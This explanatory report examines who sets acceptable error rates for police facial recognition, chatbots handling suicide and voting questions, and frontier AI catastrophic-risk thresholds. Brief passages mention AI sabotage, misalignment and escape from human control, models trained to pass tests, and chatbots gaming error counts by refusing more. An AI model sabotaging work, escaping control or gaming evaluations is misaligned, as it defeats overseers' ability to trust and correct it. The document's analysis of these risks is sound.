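Police also use facial recognition after a crime to identify a suspect from images such as a shop's camera footage. UK forces run about 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The Home Office bought the search software, which comes from the company Cognitec.

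The Home Office commissioned the NPL to test this software too. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results for a database of 180,000 photographs. A false positive here is a search for somebody who isn't in the database that returns a candidate anyway:

| Match threshold | Correct person returned | False positives, White | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
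|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 0.1% for White women and about 100 times that for Black women. It was only 0.4% for Black men, so the combined figure for Black people understates the rate for Black women.

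The person harmed by a wrong match is someone in the database who looks like the person in the footage and may become a suspect. If the people police searched for had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as the people they arrest, about 1% of searches would be for Black women. The NPL calculated that, at a threshold of 0.70, Black women would still make up 9% of the wrong people at the top of the results.

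Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. This account comes from *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, based on police documents they obtained. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates forces nationally, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. Forces then complained that they were getting fewer leads, because the higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. The following month the police went back to the lower threshold. The NPCC apparently made this decision too, under pressure from forces.

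At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56% to 14% would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a potential match. This figure doesn't show how many real suspects the police would have missed. In the NPL's test, even a threshold of 0.90 lost only about 8% of correct matches, which would suggest that many of the lost matches were wrong. But the NPL used fairly good photographs, and correct matches from blurred footage probably score much lower. The police could have checked a sample of the lost matches to see how many showed the right person.

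Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Met's facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The police had a stronger argument, which is that a missed match can leave a violent offender free. But in their documents from the time, they described the loss as one of "operational effectiveness" and measured it in potential matches, most of which could have been false.

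A higher threshold wouldn't have made every error rate equal across groups either. At 0.90, the software had no false positives in any group, but it returned the correct person in 98% of searches for Asian people and only 87% of searches for Black people. Some of the harm from those misses would fall on the victims of the people the software failed to find.

The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell the journalists which threshold the police use. However, the Home Office wrote that, at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. If this figure comes from the NPL's test, the threshold must be about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. The real database is about 100 times the size of the test database, so false positives are probably more common in practice at any given threshold.

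### Officers as a safeguard

The police reply that the software only suggests matches. In a database search, a trained operator compares the faces, then an investigating officer reviews the match and looks for other evidence. At a live deployment, an officer decides whether to approach the person. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, cites "a real police officer making the final decision" as a reason for confidence in live facial recognition.

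Officers presumably catch many mistakes. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. But the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, quoted by DIGIT, said the lack of any known harm was "more by luck than design". Forces also have no count of the people officers questioned after a wrong match.

The NPL left officers' decisions out of both tests, so the tests don't measure how much an officer's check helps. The check may be less effective than it sounds, because the software picks out the people who look most like someone on the list, so officers mainly see faces that are hard to tell apart.

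Critics object that the stop itself is a harm, even if the officer soon realises the mistake. Big Brother Watch describes it as subjecting innocent people to police identity checks. After the Met's cameras wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, he proved who he was, but he says officers detained him for 30 minutes first. He was not arrested, so a count of wrongful arrests would not include him. If officers dismissed half of the 17 false alerts in the earlier example, they would still stop eight or nine innocent people, about as many as the people they stopped who were on the list.

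Even a correct match can lead to a stop that finds no wrongdoing. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 for breaching their conditions. The other 79 stops don't count as software errors. Whether they were worthwhile depends on why the police put these people on the watchlist, not on where the match threshold was set.

The benefits are real but hard to weigh against these stops. The Home Office credits fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests in about six months, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnap. It also reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the year before, though many other things affect crime. It doesn't give the number of false alerts for the same period.

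### Who chooses the setting

The supplier has some influence because it chooses the default threshold, which stays in place unless the force changes it. For live cameras, the force can change the threshold and also decides whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. William Webster, the independent Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, has seen forces use live facial recognition in different ways. For the national database, the Home Office chose the software, and the NPCC ordered the change of threshold. The NPL can recommend a setting but can't impose one.

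The courts have required police to investigate bias, but they have not set an acceptable error rate. In 2020, in a case brought by Cardiff resident Ed Bridges, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force had also not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. This breached its equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect different groups. The judges did not find that the software was biased.

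The ruling was significant because a force can no longer defend itself by pointing out that nobody has proved bias. But the equality duty mainly governs how a public body reaches a decision, so a force that tests its software, finds a difference between groups and carefully explains why it accepts that difference might satisfy the duty. The return to the lower threshold in 2024 would be harder to defend, because the police already knew about the bias and had a setting that reduced it. Fussey doubted that their reasons would withstand legal scrutiny.

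The data protection regulator, the ICO, could not intervene in that decision because it didn't know about it. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO complained that the Home Office and police bodies had not told it about the bias despite regular contact. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (March 2026), it called on all forces to test routinely for discriminatory outcomes.

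### Legislation in late 2026

Parliament has not yet passed a specific law on police facial recognition, so forces rely on a mix of general laws and guidance. The Home Office's *Options assessment consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement* cites the Bridges judgment in arguing for a clearer framework. The government consulted from December 2025 to February 2026 and published its response on 4 November 2026. The consultation received 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 emails, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

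The government plans to put the new rules for England and Wales in a Police Reform Bill, which it had not laid before Parliament by 17 November. Police could use facial recognition only where they believe wanted people might be present. They would also need independent tests of the technology for bias by age, sex and race, and would have to follow a statutory code of practice. A new watchdog could seek an injunction against a force that broke the rules.

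Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but asked who would "determine the efficacy and acceptability of individual technological applications" (*Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response*, 2026). On 25 November the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, noting concerns about bias in facial recognition (*New inquiry*, 2026).

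Mandatory testing alone would not have changed what happened in 2024. The NPL had tested the software and found the bias, and the police still went back to the lower threshold. A rule about the threshold would have to limit the resulting errors.

Parliament couldn't sensibly write a threshold such as 0.60 into law, because similarity scores from different products are not comparable. It could instead set a maximum false alert rate for every demographic group at the threshold a force uses, and require forces to publish that threshold and their false alert rates. The NPL's photographs make this fairly practical, and the laboratory has already used them to test a third system, Corsight's Apollo 4 (National Physical Laboratory (2026)).

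The Home Office has bought new software for searching custody photographs and expects forces to be able to use it from 2027. In November 2026 it described the software as "without bias". It had earlier said, more cautiously, that the software "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". The Home Office says the NPL's results will inform the choice of setting, but if that setting again produces few leads, forces will have the same reason as in 2024 to ask for a lower one.

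## Chatbots: wrong and harmful answers with no official limit

More than a billion people use OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT every week, according to the company's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). No authority sets a maximum error rate for it or for other general-purpose chatbots. The EU AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy only of high-risk systems, a category that excludes most of these chatbots. The companies that make them therefore decide how often a chatbot may give a voter the wrong deadline or respond badly to someone who is suicidal.

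### Conversations about suicide and psychosis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. If the shares are the same now, the numbers for a billion weekly users would be about 1.5 million and 700,000.

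These figures show how often a dangerous situation arises, not how often ChatGPT handles it badly. Many of these people would be in distress whether or not they used a chatbot. The number who get a bad response is roughly:

people who get a bad response = weekly users × share in danger × share of those handled badly

OpenAI hasn't published the share handled badly in ordinary use. It has published results from tests of more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each category, and the percentage by which substandard responses fell in ordinary use after an update to its GPT-5 model:

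| | Met OpenAI's standard before the update | Met it after the update | Fall in substandard responses, test | Fall in substandard responses, ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% | 97% | 94% | about 80% |

In OpenAI's test, 9% of suicide conversations fell short, but OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. If the true failure rate among 1.2 million people were 9%, 108,000 people a week would be affected. At 1% it would be 12,000, and at 0.1% it would be 1,200.

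OpenAI presumably has an estimate of that rate, since it would need one to calculate a 65% fall. A fall from 10% to 3.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.35% are both 65%, but they would leave very different numbers of people with a bad response. There may be a good reason for publishing only the change. If the software that detects bad responses misses half of them, the rates before and after will both be wrong, but the percentage change may still be about right.

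Even the 0.15% is uncertain, because suicidal conversations are rare and detection software makes mistakes. In a million users, 0.15% is 1,500 people. If the software wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the other users, it would add about 500 people to the count. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly, and that it has to "tolerate some false positives" to detect enough of the real cases.

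The same trade-off affects what ChatGPT does during a conversation. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admitted that its software had failed to block some content because it rated the content as less serious than it was, and said it was adjusting the thresholds. As with the match threshold in police face recognition, a more sensitive setting has a drawback, which here is that it interrupts harmless conversations, such as a novelist's questions about a character.

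### Whose standard the 91% measures

OpenAI wrote the standard behind these scores. Its staff write detailed guides to good and bad responses, and outside experts review them. More than 170 clinicians helped with the 2025 work by writing ideal answers, rating responses or advising on the approach.

Clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. This disagreement matters more than the size of the test, because chance alone could move a score of 91% on 1,000 conversations by about two points either way, while a different panel of clinicians might have set a noticeably different standard. The physicians reviewing Utah's prescription pilot also often disagreed with each other.

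The 91% also comes from automated grading. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o, an older one. Their judgements are probably better evidence than the automated scores because of their clinical training.

Transluce, an outside research organisation, has since reached a similar conclusion about newer models. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026. In August 2026 it reported that newer models respond much better when a crisis is obvious, but still sometimes struggle with less clear cases, such as role-play or creative writing about suicide. The simulations may be more realistic than most, because OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, gave Transluce anonymised data on how real users talk to their chatbots.

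Results for teenagers are less encouraging. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report on a weakness in the alerts meant to warn parents. Common Sense Media called the risk unacceptable, but its verdict has no legal force.

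### Wrong answers about voting

Mistakes about voting are easier to count, because a registration deadline is either right or wrong. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products. The researchers took common questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, according to Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). The nonprofit judged that fewer than half of these, or 5.9% of all answers, could mislead a voter into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day, for instance.

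A voter's chance of getting a wrong or outdated answer depended heavily on which product they used. Claude gave such answers to one question in three, Microsoft's Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. The other four products (Perplexity, Google's Gemini and two AI features in Google Search) must have averaged about 7%, if all seven answered equal numbers of questions.

Test results can also depend on how researchers access a chatbot. In the Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers*, people who had tested AI models on election questions in 2024 acknowledged that the developer interfaces they used don't always give the same answers as the web versions. On Claude's website, for example, people who ask about registration or polling places see a banner linking to TurboVote, the nonprofit Democracy Works's voter information service. A researcher using a developer interface wouldn't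 see that banner, though the banner wouldn't correct a wrong date in the chatbot's answer.

OpenAI instead puts Democracy Works' data on deadlines and polling places directly into ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that this was live across the United States. The nonprofit published its results six days later, so many of the ChatGPT answers it graded may have come from before the change. A test that grades only the text of an answer would also count this data in OpenAI's favor but leave out Anthropic's banner.

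The timing of errors also matters, because people ask about voting most often when they have the least time left to discover a mistake. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that 0.51% of American conversations on Claude's website in a sampled week were about elections or voting. On Election Day the share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

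### How companies test their own products

A company usually starts with a written policy on what its chatbot should and shouldn't do. It then writes test questions, grades the answers and decides whether the results are good enough. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives an unusually clear example from April.

Anthropic wrote 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to produce election misinformation, and paired them with 300 legitimate ones, such as help with campaign materials. A model scored a point for refusing a harmful request or helping with a legitimate one, so a model that refused everything would score only 50%.

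Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, making one mistake in 600. By the rule of three, Opus 4.7's true failure rate on requests of this kind could still be 0.5%.

Those scores are consistent with the finding that Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one voting question in three. Anthropic tested whether Claude would help someone misuse it or refuse a proper request, while the nonprofit tested whether its answers were correct. The closest Anthropic came to testing accuracy in April was checking whether the models searched the web when asked about the midterms, which Opus did 92% of the time and Sonnet 95%. An answer given without a search is more likely to be out of date, but a search doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

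Neither Anthropic's April update nor OpenAI's 2025 announcement gives a score below which the company would withhold a model. Both companies publish separate frameworks for catastrophic harms, such as help with biological weapons. For other harms, readers have to infer what a company accepts from what it sells. In simulated attempts to manipulate public opinion, Sonnet responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 94%. Anthropic kept both on the market, with additional monitoring, so it evidently considered failure rates of 6% to 10% tolerable on that test.

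OpenAI said in 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests it runs on future models. This commits the company to measuring these failures before each release, but not to achieving any particular result.

Monitoring after release also has limits. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a very small group of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing messages they were supposed to examine. Making detection software more sensitive gives each reviewer even more to read, unless the company also hires more people.

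### Lawsuits, state laws and the FDA

American law mostly deals with harmful answers after somebody has been hurt. The court considers whether the company took reasonable care in a negligence case, or whether the product was defective in a product liability case. California courts can find a design defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweighed its benefits. A jury can thus decide how much risk was acceptable without setting a permitted error rate.

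The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. They allege that the company's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that no safeguard ended the conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help. Both counts could be accurate, because a chatbot may respond properly to most of a person's messages and still fail at the most important moment. A high rate of proper responses therefore wouldn't settle the case.

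A court has since combined several mental health cases about ChatGPT into one California proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers plan to file more, according to OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work*. Lawsuits can also end without a ruling on what was acceptable. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a boy's death to go ahead against Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

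Government lawyers can act without waiting for a family to sue. Several states sent OpenAI a subpoena as part of an investigation into users' safety, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). Such an investigation may reveal internal failure rates that the company has never published.

Some states also regulate companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. New York requires their operators to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, has a similar requirement and lets injured users sue. From July 2027, it also requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret because it leaves out people whose distress the chatbot failed to recognise. An operator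 could also report more referrals either because its chatbot had improved or because more of its users were in crisis.

The FDA's authority depends largely on what a product is for. If a company sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression, the FDA can regulate it as a medical device. The agency's advisers discussed such devices in November 2025. A general chatbot that people use as a therapist is much harder to regulate this way, even though it may have far more users in distress than any approved device would.

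### Should companies have to publish an error rate?

Published error rates would help people choose a chatbot. The difference between one wrong answer in three and one in ten matters to a voter, but voters learned of it only because a nonprofit paid for a test. Regular figures would also show whether an update had made a chatbot worse. A company can now change its standard or its thresholds without telling anyone outside the company.

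The main practical objection is that nobody agrees on what to count. Published error rates for election information in 2026 varied widely. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports error rates of up to 48% in a review of 3,000 voter guides written by AI. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. A voter guide is a poor comparison with a single answer about a deadline because it contains many facts, any of which could be wrong.

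For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, collected 2,400 answers from six models about voting in ten states. It examined the answers' accuracy, how they handled disputed claims, which sources they used, and how they differed between English and Spanish. Chatbots may also answer the same question differently for different people. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that researchers studying this thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about accuracy.

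Refusals complicate the count further. In the nonprofit's test, 32% of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. If a chatbot gets 1,000 questions, declines 320 and answers 68 incorrectly, its error rate is 6.8% of questions but 10% of answers. If companies had to report errors per question, a chatbot could improve its score by refusing more often, which would apparently affect Spanish speakers more. Page Gardner, who founded the nonprofit, might accept some of those extra refusals, since she said that AI systems that can't get simple facts right "should not be in the business of providing them".

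For conversations about suicide, a chatbot's error rate can be much higher when counted per conversation than per message. If a chatbot responds badly to one message in 1,000, and each message is an independent risk, the chance of at least one bad response in a conversation of 200 messages is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Some failures are also visible only across several messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) deals with danger that becomes apparent only gradually, so each reply might look reasonable by itself.

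Another objection is that companies would train their models to pass the test. OpenAI reported that after an update, substandard responses about psychosis, mania and similar symptoms fell by 89% in its test but by 65% in real conversations. The test conversations were deliberately hard and left more room for improvement, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI trained its model to pass the test. But a law that required only the test score would have made the update look better than it was. Companies would also worry that a published failure rate could help people who sue them.

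Election officials could answer these objections fairly well for questions about voting logistics. They know the correct answers, and they could write new questions for each election and keep them secret until after the test. They could test the products voters use and report refusals separately from errors. About 300 answers without a mistake would show, with 95% confidence, that a chatbot's error rate on such questions was below 1%.

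A limit would still need some basis. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI should be compared with existing ways of searching, which were never perfect. The comparison makes sense for foreign propaganda, where readers have to weigh conflicting sources, but it seems too lenient for a polling date, because voters could find the right date on an official website and a chatbot could link to it.

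Mental health is harder because the experts who would have to write the answers disagree about a quarter of the time. A legal maximum would be premature while they disagree this often. Companies could still publish their estimated failure rate in ordinary use, explain how they define a failure, and let outside clinicians check a sample. OpenAI has already told the public that its rate fell by 65%, so publishing the resulting rate would be an obvious first step.

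## Catastrophic risk from the most capable models

No AI model has helped someone start an epidemic, so researchers cannot measure how often this happens, as they can with chatbots that give voters the wrong deadline. A single case could kill thousands of people. A company that releases a model that could give such help therefore accepts a probability of disaster that can only be estimated.

A clean record is weak evidence about that probability. No AI model has caused a catastrophe of this kind in the four years since ChatGPT was released in November 2022. By the calculation behind the rule of three, four clean years are compatible with an annual probability of up to 53%. For most of that time, models were also weaker than today's. Aircraft engineers can calculate the risk of a rare disaster from the failure rates of parts, but there are no such rates for calculating the risk from a terrorist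 using a chatbot.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares two ways of limiting catastrophic risk from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A risk threshold combines a likelihood with a severity, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Limits for aircraft and reactors work the same way. A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and is used as a stand-in for risk.

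A model's capabilities are easier to measure than the risk it poses, because evaluators can give it tasks and see how it does. But the risk also depends on how many people would try to misuse the model, whether its safeguards would stop them, and how well society could respond. A company that sets a capability threshold without considering these things may set it much too high or too low.

Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest using a risk threshold to help set the capability threshold. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is tolerable. It then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to harm, and works out how capable an AI model could be before the estimated risk exceeded that limit. The same calculation shows how good the safeguards on a more capable model would have to be.

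### A limit of ten expected deaths a year

Suppose a regulator decides that the misuse of any one model for biological attacks may cause at most 10 expected deaths a year. Expected deaths are the number of deaths multiplied by their probability. The company's experts make these estimates (all the figures are invented):

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Groups that try to use the model for an attack each year | 2 |
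| Chance that a group gets past the model's safeguards | 10% |
| Chance that the model then enables it to make a weapon it could not otherwise have made | 1% |
| Chance that it manages to release the weapon | 50% |
| Deaths if it does | 10,000 |

2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 10 expected deaths a year

The model is exactly at the limit, so the 1% in the third step marks the capability threshold. If a more capable model raised that figure to 5%, the company would need safeguards that only 2% of groups could get past. To apply the threshold, evaluators would need a test, such as measuring how many difficult laboratory steps people with basic training can complete with the model's help, and someone would have to judge which score corresponds to a 1% chance of a working weapon.

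Suppose the experts agree on everything except the third step, which they put somewhere between 0.3% and 3%. Expected deaths then range from 3, which is low enough for the company to release the model, to 30, which is three times the limit. Showing directly that the chance is below 1% would take 299 failed attempts to make a weapon, and nobody can ethically run even one. If the experts also put the chance of getting past the safeguards between 3% and 30%, expected deaths range from about 1 to about 90.

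The limit itself is just as open to dispute. Ten expected deaths a year could mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths or a 1 in 100 million chance of a billion. Many people would consider the second much worse, and regulators in other industries often set separate limits for large disasters. Koessler and colleagues report that, for accidents that kill 1,000 people, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances is a likelihood of 1 in 10,000 a year, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion. The invented limit of ten deaths is more lenient than either, since it allows a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people.

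The limit also covers only one model and one kind of attack. If 20 models were each at the limit, the total would be 200 expected deaths a year. American rocket launch regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, then replaced the three limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million. A combined limit for AI would keep the total from rising as companies released more models, but a regulator would have to divide it among competitors.

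### What companies have published

Most leading AI companies now publish a safety framework, a policy on how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

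Companies evidently find it easier to write down who makes decisions than how much risk is acceptable. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would have scored 75% on governance, which includes who may approve a release, but only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation. These scores depend on the researchers' judgement, and they measure what companies have written down rather than what they do.

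Anthropic and OpenAI have since revised their frameworks without adding a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, concerns models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons. The threshold for automating AI research includes numbers, but they describe what models can do rather than how likely they are to cause a disaster. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is the probable cause.

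Anthropic also publishes regular assessments of its overall risk, which it describes on its website as reports that "quantify risk" (Anthropic, 2026). But its February *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) summarises its conclusions in words. It rates the risk from sabotage by AI as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". A reader can't tell whether "very low" means 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

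To explain which kinds of sabotage matter most, the February report gives the example of sabotage that makes a global catastrophe at least 50% more likely. That could be an increase from 1 in a million to 1.5 in a million, or from 10% to 15%. Koessler and colleagues want companies to state increases in absolute terms for this reason. They point out that 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

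METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's section on automated research with access to some unpublished material and found that the report did not adequately support its "very low" rating. In August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the risk of AI acting against people's intentions in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company's argument by itself supported "very low", but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. Raising the rating for that reason is sensible, but without numbers nobody outside the company can tell how much the estimate changed.

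OpenAI comes closer to setting a risk threshold, which needs both a severity and a likelihood. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to explain how the company complies with Californian and EU rules (OpenAI, 2026), defines a harm as severe if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The company won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". It says it estimates both the severity and the probability of most of these risks, but its rules for accepting a risk don't give a maximum probability.

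OpenAI bases decisions about particular models on two capability thresholds, High and Critical. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before a High model is deployed, and also during development for a Critical one. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached Critical in cybersecurity. The company treats a model as over the threshold unless it can rule that out, which puts the burden of proof on the company. A model that crosses the threshold can still be released. GPT-6 Astra is now on the market with a Critical rating, and the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) supports that rating.

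Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". It too relies on capability levels, and in April 2026 it added another set, called tracked capability levels. It doesn't attach a probability to "acceptable" in its description of the process.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Several companies also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what is already available. They reason that if anyone can download an equally capable model, keeping another one off the market will prevent little harm. Koessler and colleagues think this is usually the right measure for dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, but it doesn't suit a danger that AI itself creates, such as a system escaping human control.

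The difficulty is choosing a baseline for measuring the risk a new model adds. A company could compare the model with a world without AI, with its own previous model or with its competitors' latest ones. If the baseline includes the latest models, it rises with every release that adds risk. Suppose a rule allows each new model to add up to 5 expected deaths a year to the risk from those already available. Ten releases could together add 50 expected deaths a year, even though each complied with the rule. A total limit of 10 added deaths a year, measured from a fixed starting point, would have blocked the third release.

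Some thresholds use a fixed baseline. OpenAI judges how much a model helps novices make biological or chemical weapons relative to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's baseline for new kinds of weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This keeps the capability threshold from drifting, but a company can still cite its competitors when it decides whether to go ahead.

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. It has since changed its position, arguing that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe. It still promises to report the absolute risk. If it considers the industry-wide risk high but continues partly because others pose similar risks, it must publish an analysis of its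 competitors, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to get governments to act.

Normally Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve it. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the reports as a way for Anthropic to signal that industry-wide risk has become unacceptable. But such a signal wouldn't oblige the company to stop.

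Anthropic's argument may well be right about the effect of one company pausing, but every company can make the same argument. Koessler and colleagues warn that each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to, and Stelling and colleagues think comparisons with competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this. The company promises that if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise is hard to enforce because Anthropic itself would judge how far behind its competitors are.

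### What governments require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, requires companies that sign it to define in advance which risks they will accept. They must set measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, allow a safety margin, and not proceed if the risk is unacceptable. Estimates of probability are optional. Signing is voluntary, but it is a way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. As with high-risk systems, the company sets the limit and the authorities review it.

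California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law may therefore favour vague promises, because they are harder to break. New York's legislature went further in June 2025 and passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred companies from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing amendments with legislators that brought it closer to California's law.

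Congress had three major proposals before it in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and had passed none of them. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and all would leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in how much else they require:

- **The revised FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
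- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

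If a regulator could block dangerous models, the final decision would move from companies to the government. The regulator would still need some basis for deciding how much danger is too much.

### Who experts think should decide

In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts from government, business, universities and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part. Their average ratings on who should set thresholds were:

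| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels including governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

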